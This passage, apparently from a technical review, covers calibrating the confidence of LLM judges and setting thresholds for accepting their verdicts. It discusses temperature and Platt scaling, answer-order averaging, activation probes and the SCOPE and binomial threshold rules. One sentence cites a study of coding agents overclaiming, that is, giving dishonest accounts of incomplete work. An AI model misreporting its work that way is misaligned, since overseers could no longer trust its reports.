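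On Gemma, though, dividing the original gaps by one constant achieved most of the reduction in distance and gave slightly lower expected calibration error than the extra training did (0.083 compared with 0.088). The extra training mainly improved the judge's choice of reply. A bigger worry is that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the votes by role-playing different people. In the one test with human annotators, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three people on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but this test didn't measure whether the predicted vote shares were right.

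The kidney study shows why that difference matters. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, which raised the best model's accuracy at predicting new decisions from 58.0% to 76.7%. When the data included cases where people were undecided and flipped a coin, the models learned to flip coins too, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

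A perfect forecast of the vote share doesn't show whether individuals are torn or the population is divided. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) describes a population as a mixture of groups with different beliefs. Suppose that in one population, everyone is torn over the dying mother's request and would choose either action half the time. In another, half the people hold a belief that leads them to refuse 90% of the time, and the other half hold one that leads them to refuse 10% of the time. The correct forecast for both populations is 0.5, a gap of zero. In the divided population, someone who knew each person's belief could predict the votes better, by an average of 0.37 nats per vote. Information about each voter, such as age or religion, can provide part of that improvement, to the extent that it predicts what people believe.

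## Correcting the gap or using another confidence signal

The easiest way to correct an overconfident judge is to shrink its likelihood gaps, which takes some labelled pairs and almost no computation. This can make its confidence match its accuracy, but it can't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. That requires new information, which an operator can get by running the judge again, asking it a different question or reading its internal activations.

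### Rescaling the gap

To fit a temperature, an operator collects pairs for which the better answer is known, records the gap $g_i$ in favour of the answer the judge picked, and sets $o_i$ to 1 if the pick was right and 0 if it was wrong. The temperature $T$ is the value that minimises the average negative log-likelihood

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[o_i \ln \sigma(g_i/T) + (1-o_i)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g_i/T)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

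where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With only one number to find, trying a range of values is enough.

The invented judge from earlier was right on 45 of 60 verdicts with a gap of 2.94 nats and on 24 of 40 with a gap of 0.62. Its loss is lowest at a temperature of $T = 2.6$, which shrinks the gaps to 1.13 and 0.24 nats and the confidences to 0.76 and 0.56. Expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.14 to 0.02. However, 100 verdicts give only a rough estimate of the temperature. Its 95% interval is about 1.7 to 5.3, so the corrected confidence for the wide gaps could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.85. The operator should also measure the new ECE on fresh pairs, since the pairs used for fitting will make the calibration look better than it is.

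Real judges sometimes need less correction than this. A temperature of 1.75, which turns 3 nats into 1.7, brought the small trained judge in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) close to perfect calibration. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each judge and each quality being judged, minimising ECE against human judgments instead of maximising log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is probably safer because it doesn't depend on bins. If the judge is used to rank chatbots, the choice of labels also matters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* calibrates each chatbot's scores using only human votes between other chatbots, so no vote on the chatbot being ranked influences its result.

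On disputed items, the operator can fit the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels. A baseline in *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) does this by minimising the Brier score against the full distribution of human annotations. With majority labels, every verdict for the more popular answer counts as right, however divided people were, so the fit favours wider gaps.

None of this changes AUROC, because dividing every gap by the same number, or applying any other strictly increasing function, keeps the gaps in the same order. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg recalibrated the 0–100 scores of five judges with an increasing function and used them to pick the best of several responses. The judges' average share of the possible gain over random choice fell by only 0.3 points. Adding response length to the calibration raised that share by 2.6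 points, mainly by breaking ties. But it also made the judges 3.7 points less likely to rank two responses correctly when the scores weren't tied, so extra information can make the order worse as well as better.

Using different temperatures for different kinds of pair is an exception, because it changes how pairs of one kind rank against pairs of another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, which a single correction can't account for. Suppose a judge has a gap of 2 nats on every pair, and is right on 90 of 100 coding pairs and 60 of 100 writing pairs. Its AUROC is 0.50. Temperatures of 0.9 for coding and 4.9 for writing give the right confidences, 0.90 and 0.60, and raise the pooled AUROC to 0.70. Within each kind, the confidences still don't separate right judgments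 from wrong ones, so this helps with triage over a mixed set but not with close calls on writing.

A single temperature also can't lower confidence below 0.5, since a positive gap stays positive however much it shrinks. Platt scaling adds a constant, replacing $g/T$ with $ag + b$. For the invented judge, $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.22$ give exactly 0.75 and 0.60. The constant matters most when a model is confidently wrong most of the time. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the written confidence of Gemma3-1B on a science exam had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. For a judge choosing between two answers, a corrected confidence below 0.5 means the other answer is more likely to be right.

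Isotonic regression is even more flexible and fits any non-decreasing function, but it can give the same confidence to many verdicts that previously had different ones. In the same tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one. These ties can change AUROC and leave an operator with few places to set a cutoff. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which tested these methods on scores combined from several judges, found that isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores, and recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

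*Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating whether another model's response is correct, had an expected calibration error of 0.271 on subject areas missing from its training. Platt scaling on about 100 labelled examples cut this to 0.050, but the method was still worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones on those subjects than on the ones it was trained on.

A low ECE after such a correction is therefore weak evidence that the underlying signal is informative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applied four corrections to several confidence scores in a task about secret words. Each correction brought the ECE of almost every score close to zero, including scores that carried almost no information, so the low ECE came mostly from the labels used to fit the corrections. The corrections worked less well on words that were absent from the fitting data, because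 some words were harder than others.

### Averaging both orders

Running the judge a second time with the answers swapped adds information. If a verdict depends on position, averaging the probabilities from the two runs moves it closer to 0.5, so it drops down the ranking. Badshah and colleagues compared the averaged probability with the probability from a single run on 19 combinations of judge and benchmark. The table shows six of them.

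| Judge and benchmark | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both | ECE, one order | ECE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.234 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 0.739 | 0.809 | 0.140 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-Bench | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.198 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.138 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.268 | 0.136 |
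| Skywork-Critic-8B, RewardBench | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.059 | 0.039 |

ECE fell in all 19 cases and accuracy rose in 18, usually by a point or two. AUROC rose in 16, but the median change was only 0.01. The largest AUROC gain, from 0.70 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B, is therefore a poor guide to what another judge would gain.

For most judges, the improvement in calibration alone makes averaging the two answer orders worth a second run. Averaging doesn't replace temperature scaling, though. Qwen2.5-14B still had an ECE of 0.174 on MT-Bench after averaging, so an operator should average the two orders first and then fit the temperature to the result.

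### Asking the judge for a probability

An operator can also ask the judge to state how sure it is, which is possible even when a service hides its token probabilities. Two of the studies seem to conflict on whether this helps.

Landesberg compared written probabilities with token log-probabilities on 490 pairs. The table groups the pairs by the probability the judge gave to answer A and shows how often A was in fact better.

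| Probability of A | Written, average | A better | Log-probability, average | A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error, with all five groups counted equally, was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for log-probabilities. Most log-probabilities fell in the top and bottom groups, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting the groups by size would make log-probabilities look worse. Landesberg recommends written probabilities for deciding which verdicts to trust.

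Badshah and colleagues also found that written confidence had a lower ECE than label probabilities in 10 of the 12 main combinations of judge and benchmark. But written confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in all 12, so it was useless for deciding which verdicts to trust.

These results are compatible because calibration and discrimination are different properties. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 80.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. If it had written 0.87 after every verdict, its ECE would have been about 0.07 and its AUROC exactly 0.5. Its actual ECE was 0.073 and its AUROC was 0.472. Both studies support the claim that written confidence is better calibrated than raw label probabilities, but Landesberg's average error doesn't measure discrimination.

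There also seems to be a real difference in discrimination. In Landesberg's data, the answer favoured by the written probability was better 76% to 88% of the time in the outer groups, but only 46% to 59% of the time in the groups next to them. The more extreme probabilities were therefore more reliable, which wasn't true of the scores Badshah and colleagues collected.

The prompts may be part of the reason. Badshah and colleagues asked for a verdict and then "a score between 0.0 (total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty)". The judge was therefore scoring a verdict it had already given, and the prompt didn't define the score as the probability of being right. Landesberg asked only for the probability that response A was better, with no verdict. The judges probably differed too. Badshah and colleagues used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Landesberg doesn't name the judge used for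 this comparison, but the paper's main pairwise tests used GPT-5.

Other experiments suggest that discrimination depends more on the judge and calibration more on the prompt. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had judges reason, mention any doubts, and then give a verdict with a score for how likely it was to be correct. On JudgeBench, the AUROC of that score was 0.47 for an 8B Llama judge, 0.58 for a 70B one and 0.69 for Qwen 32B. The much stronger GPT-6, which wrote a probability for each label in the comparison with JEV, reached 0.91 on the 350-pair version of JudgeBench.

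Tian and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the prompt on factual questions. On science questions, ChatGPT's written confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it first listed four guesses with a probability for each. Their measure of how well confidence ranked the answers barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.763. No study here varied the prompt and the judge separately on pairs of answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that the prompt mainly affects calibration and the judge mainly affects ranking.

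Some judges can't use written confidence. For Skywork-Critic, which was trained only to choose between answers, the AUROC of written confidence was 0.500 on three benchmarks, and the ECE was almost exactly the model's accuracy minus 0.5 each time. The recorded confidence must have been 0.5 on practically every pair, perhaps because the software used that value when it found no score to read.

Written scores also tend to bunch on a few round numbers. When Qwen3-32B classified texts in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), five values made up 92% of its scores. Where token probabilities are available, the operator can average over the digits the model might have written. If it gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1 as the first decimal, and each digit stands for the middle of its range,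 the confidence is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.90$$

Averaging over digits in a similar way almost eliminated the bunching. AUROC was 0.9 points higher than for the plain written score and 4.7 points higher than for the probability of the class label.

### Repeated samples and simulated annotators

If a judge answers the same question ten times and picks A eight times, 0.8 can serve as its confidence in A. When the judge gives only a label, this is an inefficient way to estimate a probability that the software could read directly. Five samples also often fail to distinguish between high probabilities, since all five match 95% of the time when the label's probability is 0.99 and 77% of the time when it is 0.95. Sampling makes more sense when the judge reasons before answering, because each run may follow a different argument.

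Badshah and colleagues drew five samples per pair from two Qwen judges. The share of samples that agreed had an AUROC at or below 0.5, no better than chance, in five of six tests. That would be odd if sampling only meant drawing the label again.

In the same test, majority voting reportedly made the 7B judge about 10 points more accurate on MT-Bench. Resampling a label can hardly produce that gain, because the majority converges on the label that was already more likely. The samples may therefore have come from a different set-up, which is a reason for some caution about the low AUROC.

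There is better evidence that a model's agreement with itself is a weak signal of correctness, especially in strong models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between this agreement and whether the model's majority answer was correct. The most consistent frontier model had agreement of about 0.8 or more on 77% of its entries for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work in which detectors that rely on consistency do worse than chance on errors that a model repeats every time.

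Sampling also finds little variation when a judge is very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified how honestly coding agents had reported 774 incomplete pieces of work. Its verdict was the same in all eight runs for 91.1% of them, so sampling would give all of those a confidence of 1.

Disagreement between samples may help someone decide where to spend a review budget, even though it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Landesberg had a judge score each response five times and compared the spread of the scores with how much a prompt would gain from a stronger judge. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the margin between the top two scores. Prompts with a wider spread contained, if anything, slightly fewer errors, but those errors were more serious.

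Badshah and colleagues simulated annotators by varying the prompt. They ran a judge five times on each pair, each time with five different worked examples from a pool of 50, and used the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. Compared with a single label reading, this improved ECE but worsened AUROC for both Qwen judges on all three main benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B's ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.182 and its AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.600. Averaging the two answer orders gave better results than simulated annotators on both measures in that case, with fewer than half as many runs.

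### Reading the judge's activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from them. Radharapu and colleagues took the activations at the last token from a middle layer of the judge and fitted a linear formula,

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. They chose the weights to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts marked right or wrong, half from questions with checkable answers and half from human preferences. The result, cut off at 0 and 1, is the confidence. The judge itself doesn't change, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a run.

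The table compares the ECE of the probe, written confidence, and majority votes over ten samples. The first two rows use held-out verdicts from PPE, the source of the probe's training data, and the other rows use benchmarks that were not in the training data.

| Judge and benchmark | Written | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE checkable questions | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE checkable questions | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
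| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did well on JudgeBench but was underconfident on the easier RewardBench. Qwen 32B was right on about 94% of RewardBench pairs, so an ECE of 0.106 implies an average confidence of about 0.83 if the probe was underconfident throughout. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the way probes reduce overconfidence, and argue that caution suits medical or legal uses, where accepting a wrong verdict can have serious consequences. A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on harder pairs. The same judge was right on only 67% of the human preference pairs in PPE, so the probe may have learned to give confidence scores that are too low for easier pairs. If so, Platt scaling on some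 labelled easy pairs should remove much of the bias. Without it, an operator who sends every verdict with confidence below 0.9 to a person would request many unnecessary reviews.

The probe's advantage in calibration is also less impressive because it was trained on 4,000 labels and the other signals used none. Platt scaling on written confidence, fitted to the same labels, might have removed most of that advantage. AUROC is a fairer comparison. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was slightly higher than written confidence's for Llama 70B (0.581 compared with 0.580) and Qwen 32B (0.712 compared with 0.692), but lower for GPT-OSS-20B (0.620 compared with 0.645). Token probabilities scored near 0.51 for the Llama and Qwen judges, so the probe and written confidence both beat them, by a clear margin for Qwen.

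A probe can also predict which answer is better instead of whether the verdict is right. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested this on 64 open-weight judges. On pairs designed to mislead, the probe agreed with people clearly more often than the judges' verdicts did. The advantage largely disappeared on scoring tasks where surface features such as style didn't predict the human labels. So the activations sometimes contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect, mostly when presentation has misled the judge.

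Probes require access to the model's weights and enough verdicts with known answers. They may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Training the judge, and a comparison of the signals

The most resource-intensive remedy is to train the judge itself. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to match vote shares, and this improved the choice of answer as well as the probabilities. Rescaling can improve only the probabilities. Training a model to state its confidence can also improve discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning models that answered questions rather than judged pairs raised the AUROC of confidence read from the digit probabilities from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question.

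It makes sense for most operators to first average the gap over both answer orders, then fit a temperature or Platt scaling to the result, and then compare its AUROC with that of a probability the model writes out for the same labelled pairs. The table compares each option with a single label reading.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per pair | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
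| Temperature or Platt scaling | Label probabilities, 100 or more labelled pairs | No extra runs | Much better on similar pairs | Unchanged |
| Separate scaling for each kind of pair | The same, with labels for each kind | No extra runs | Better on mixed sets | Can improve between kinds, not within them |
| Both orders averaged | Label probabilities | Two runs | Better in all 19 tests | Usually slightly better |
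| Written probability | Text only | One short run | Usually better | Near chance for weak judges, good for some strong ones |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Five to ten runs | Varies by model | Weak, with little variation in consistent judges |
| Simulated annotators | Text and a pool of labelled examples | Five longer runs | Better | Worse in all six tests |
| Activation probe | Model weights, about 4,000 labelled verdicts | One run | Much better on hard sets, underconfident on easy ones | About the same as written confidence |
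| Fine-tuning | Model weights, thousands of labels or votes | One run after training | Better | Can improve |

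## Setting a threshold for accepting a judgment

Triage by confidence, also called selective evaluation, needs a threshold above which the operator accepts the judge's verdict. The operator usually starts from a tolerable error rate, such as 10% of the accepted verdicts, and needs the threshold that achieves it. Operators can rarely get this threshold from the judge's own probabilities. They can usually find it using a few hundred labelled pairs, though this often means accepting far fewer verdicts. For pairs that don't meet the threshold, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge search the web for evidence and try again before it abstains.

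### Accepting everything above 0.9

Accepting every verdict with a confidence above 0.9 can still miss a 10% error target. Badshah and colleagues tested this rule on four open judges, using the label probabilities with the answers shown in a single order. On MT-Bench, the rule accepted 81% to 95% of the verdicts, and 18% to 25% of those were wrong. Accepting everything gave error rates of 22% to 27%. The rule helped very little because the judges were so overconfident that most of their verdicts were above 0.9.

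The rule is also wrong for a perfectly calibrated judge, where it is stricter than necessary. It limits the error of the least confident accepted verdict, but the target is for the average error among all accepted verdicts. Suppose the target is 10% and calibrated confidences are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Accepting every verdict gives an average confidence of 0.9, so the error rate is exactly 10%. A threshold of 0.9 would reject half the verdicts and lower the error rate to 5%.

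An operator could instead take some labelled pairs and pick the loosest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Badshah and colleagues tested this too, choosing the threshold on half of their 2,000 pairs and measuring the error on the other half, over 1,000 random splits. On MT-Bench, the average error on the held-out pairs was 10.2% to 12.4%. This overshoot is expected because searching for the loosest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed by luck. There are two main ways to allow for this.

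### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, use an exact binomial bound. Suppose a threshold accepts $k$ labelled verdicts and $e$ of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate $R$ at which a sample would contain $e$ errors or fewer with probability $\delta$:

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(k, R) \le e\bigr) = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the true error rate at that threshold is below the bound for at least 90% of the samples an operator might draw. The method then goes through a list of thresholds.

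1. Before looking at the labelled pairs, list the thresholds from strictest to loosest, starting at, say, 0.999.
2. At each threshold, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and compute the bound.
3. Continue while the bound is at or below the target. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

This is fixed-sequence testing. The order matters because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had a 10% chance of passing and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 88% of the time, by the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, however long the list is.

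Even the strictest threshold can pass only if it accepts enough verdicts. With 21 accepted verdicts and no errors, the bound is still 10.4%, so a 10% target requires at least 22 accepted verdicts.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to a cascade of three judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral falls below its threshold, and GPT-4 judges what remains. Pairs that fall below all three thresholds get no verdict. On TL;DR, a set of human preferences between summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement with people. The cascade reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits while accepting 55.7% of the pairs, and the two cheaper judges supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4 alone, with its threshold set by the observed error and no bound, accepted 57.7% of the pairs but reached the target in only 47.5%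 of splits. The extra reliability seems to have reduced coverage only slightly here, although the cascade also had three judges to draw on.

### The SCOPE rule

Badshah and colleagues call their method SCOPE. They take its threshold rule from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*. For a target error rate $\alpha$, a threshold that accepts $k$ labelled verdicts with $e$ errors passes if

$$e - \alpha k \le -1$$

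At a 10% target, each accepted verdict lowers the total by 0.1 if it is right and raises it by 0.9 if it is wrong. The operator checks every threshold and uses the loosest one that passes, even if some stricter ones fail. If none passes, the judge abstains on everything.

With 50 accepted verdicts and 4 errors, the total is 4 − 5 = −1, which passes. With 5 errors the total is 0, which fails, even though 5 errors in 50 is exactly 10%. The rule is equivalent to requiring $(e+1)/k \le \alpha$, which amounts to assuming that the next verdict will be wrong. At a 10% target, it requires at least ten accepted verdicts, and if there are exactly ten, all must be right.

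The binomial bound is much harder to satisfy with so few verdicts. The table uses a 10% target and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Errors among 50 accepted | Total under the SCOPE rule | SCOPE rule | Binomial bound | Binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | passes | 4.5% | passes |
| 1 | −4 | passes | 7.6% | passes |
| 2 | −3 | passes | 10.3% | fails |
| 3 | −2 | passes | 12.9% | fails |
| 4 | −1 | passes | 15.4% | fails |
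| 5 | 0 | fails | 17.8% | fails |

With 4 errors in 50, the observed rate is 8%, but a true rate of 15% wouldn't be very surprising. An observed rate of 8% would pass the binomial test only with a little over 400 accepted verdicts. The two rules get closer as the sample grows. Among 500 accepted verdicts, SCOPE allows 49 errors and the binomial test about 40.

Wang and colleagues also extend the rule to two models. If the first model is unsure, the question goes to the second, and accepted answers and errors are counted across both. The operator searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most answers. Because there are many more pairs than single thresholds, there are also more chances for one to pass by luck.

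### What each method promises

Jung and colleagues guarantee that, for at least 90% of the labelled samples an operator might draw, the resulting threshold keeps the true error rate among accepted verdicts at or below the target. SCOPE's guarantee covers only the average across all such samples, so any single threshold can miss the target.

The misses can be fairly large. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5-7B's error under SCOPE averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across splits. The limited number of accepted test verdicts explains about 2.5 points of that, and the rest comes from differences between thresholds. If the results were spread evenly around the average, nearly half of the splits had an error above 10%. Someone who sets one threshold and relies on it for a year would probably want the binomial guarantee, while SCOPE makes more sense for someone who sets many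 and cares about total errors.

SCOPE also claims too much in its theorem, which assumes only that the labelled and future pairs are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source in no particular order). Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In about 11% of samples, its ten most confident labelled verdicts will all be right by chance, which is enough to pass at a 10% target. The operator then starts accepting verdicts, and on average 20% of them are wrong, whatever the threshold. That is twice the error rate the theorem allows, although the operator would accept few verdicts in such a case, which limits the harm. This judge is much less likely to pass the binomial test. If the test's first threshold accepts 22 verdicts, the judge would pass less than 1% of the time.

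The proof assumes without justification that a new pair is still interchangeable with the labelled pairs after those pairs have determined the threshold. The usual fix requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens, but SCOPE's total goes down with each right verdict and up with each wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which developed this kind of guarantee, showed that it can fail badly for losses that move both ways. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, make the same objection to the rule in *LEC*. Their version also requires every stricter candidate threshold to pass, and they claim only that it controls the error as the number of labelled examples grows.

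*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a weaker version of the guarantee for a close relative of the SCOPE rule. This version allows the error rate to exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. The amount is small if confidence ranks errors well, because the running error rate then crosses the target cleanly and the threshold hardly moves. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that for a finite list of thresholds, the excess error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as labels are added.

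This probably matters little for the judges and benchmarks where SCOPE worked best. On MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, SCOPE's average error at the 10% target was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges. This matters more where confidence barely predicts whether a judgment is correct, and operators most need the protection in those cases.

### How many verdicts are left

A judge that abstains on nearly everything can meet any error target, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of verdicts accepted. The table shows both for MT-Bench at the 10% target.

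| Judge | Accepted above 0.9 | Error | Accepted by SCOPE | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 25.1% | 25% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 23.1% | 50% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 20.0% | 50% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81% | 18.4% | 54% | 9.8% |

So between 46% and 75% of the pairs would still need another judge or a person. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, SCOPE accepted 59% to 98% of verdicts. On JudgeBench, it accepted 2% of verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 11% from Qwen2.5-14B. The 7B judge's average error of 5.2% there is weak evidence of success, because SCOPE must have accepted almost nothing in many of the splits.

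Coverage depends heavily on the target. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, it was 7% at a 5% error target, 54% at 10% and 79% at 15%. Jung and colleagues' cascade shows the same trade-off on TL;DR, where it accepted 96% of pairs at a target of 70% agreement and 29% at a target of 95%. Plotting coverage against the target for their own judge would help an operator choose a target, since a slightly looser one may greatly reduce human work.

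SCOPE accepted 25% of Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench verdicts, compared with 10% for the uncorrected threshold. SCOPE's rule can't explain the increase, because any threshold that brings the total down to −1 also has an observed error below 10%, so SCOPE can never accept more verdicts than the uncorrected threshold on the same scores. SCOPE accepted more here because it used confidence averaged over both answer orders, while the uncorrected threshold used confidence from a single reading.

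The comparison with Jung and colleagues' test has a similar problem. Badshah and colleagues' version of the test accepted 17% to 23% of MT-Bench verdicts, but it measured confidence as the share of five simulated annotators who agreed. That share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and in practice the test could accept only unanimous verdicts. Jung and colleagues averaged the annotators' probabilities, which gives a much finer ranking. A fair comparison would run both rules on the same scores.

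SCOPE doesn't need many labels. It accepted 36% of Llama-3.1-70B's MT-Bench verdicts with 50 labelled pairs, 50% with 200 pairs, and 55% with 1,000.

### When more confidence doesn't mean fewer errors

Jung and colleagues start from the strictest threshold because they assume monotonicity, meaning that the error rate among accepted verdicts rises steadily as the threshold loosens. This assumption can fail if a judge makes its most confident mistakes on one kind of pair, such as pairs where the wrong answer is better presented.

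Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the 50 most confident labelled verdicts include 8 errors while the next 150 include 3. Accepting all 200 would give 11 errors, or 5.5%, with a binomial bound of about 8%. Fixed-sequence testing would accept nothing if its strictest threshold accepts only the top 50, because it would fail at the first step. SCOPE, which picks the loosest threshold that passes, would accept all 200. This meets the target even though 16% of the 50 most confident verdicts are wrong.

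Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found such failures in real data. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always rise with its confidence, whether the researchers estimated that confidence from label probabilities or from simulated annotators. They saw the same problem with Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena when they used simulated annotators.

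Their remedy is to learn a confidence score that puts verdicts in the right order. They show the judge each pair many times, each time after a different set of worked examples from the simulated annotators, and record the probability it gives to the first answer. A small neural network turns this list of probabilities into one score between 0 and 1. To train it, they take a verdict $i$ that agrees with the human label and a verdict $j$ that doesn't, and minimise

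$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(C_i - C_j - \gamma)/0.1}\right)$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the two scores and $\gamma$ is a margin. The loss is small only when the right verdict scores higher by clearly more than the margin. A wide margin makes the ranking more likely to hold on new pairs, but it is harder to achieve on the training pairs. The researchers therefore adjust the margin during training, guided by a bound they prove on how often the score will misorder new pairs.

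This improved the ranking for every judge and dataset they tested. For Qwen2.5-72B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, AUROC was 0.55 with label probabilities, 0.65 with simulated annotators and 0.71 with the learned score. The same network reached 0.66 when trained without a margin.

They then used each signal in a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$. The table shows how many of 1,000 random splits met the target, with coverage in brackets.

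| Confidence signal | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 86.9% (38%) | 0% (59%) | 87.1% (56%) | 74.9% (44%) |
| Simulated annotators | 90.8% (34%) | 46.9% (31%) | 90.2% (52%) | 73.6% (46%) |
| Learned score | 94.8% (38%) | 51.6% (37%) | 92.7% (56%) | 79.2% (48%) |

The learned score did best on every dataset, but it met the target in 90% of splits on only two. With a cascade that started from Mistral-7B, its success rate stayed below 90% on every dataset, ranging from 42.8% to 82.1%.

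The monotonicity assumption, which Jin and colleagues blame for such failures, can't be the whole explanation. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves that fixed-sequence testing controls errors for any order fixed in advance. A bad order only makes the test stop early, which lowers coverage. It shouldn't lead the test to accept 59% of the pairs and miss the target every time. Noise in the test sets could push some splits below the target, but not all. The failures might come from a difference between the labelled and test pairs, or from a departure from the fixed sequence when setting thresholds for the whole cascade.

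*Learn then Test* also offers a less demanding remedy for a bad order, which is to start the test at several points in the list and divide $\delta$ among them. In the example with 8 errors in the top 50, a second starting point at the threshold that accepts all 200 would pass even with $\delta$ cut to 0.05. The learned score, by comparison, needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset, and with five simulated annotators and five examples each, the judge has to run 155 times on every pair.

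### New pairs, subgroups and disputed labels

Both methods assume that future pairs resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by setting the threshold on one benchmark and using it on another. With a threshold from RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B's error was 19.3% on MT-Bench and 20.3% on Chatbot Arena, about twice the target. With a threshold from MT-Bench, its error on RewardBench was only 3.5%, but the threshold accepted 67% of the verdicts when it could have accepted 98%. Setting the threshold on pairs that are too easy is therefore the more serious mistake, because it lets through too many errors, whereas setting it on pairs that are too hard only rejects verdicts that could have been accepted. A new prompt or a new version of the judge also needs a new threshold.

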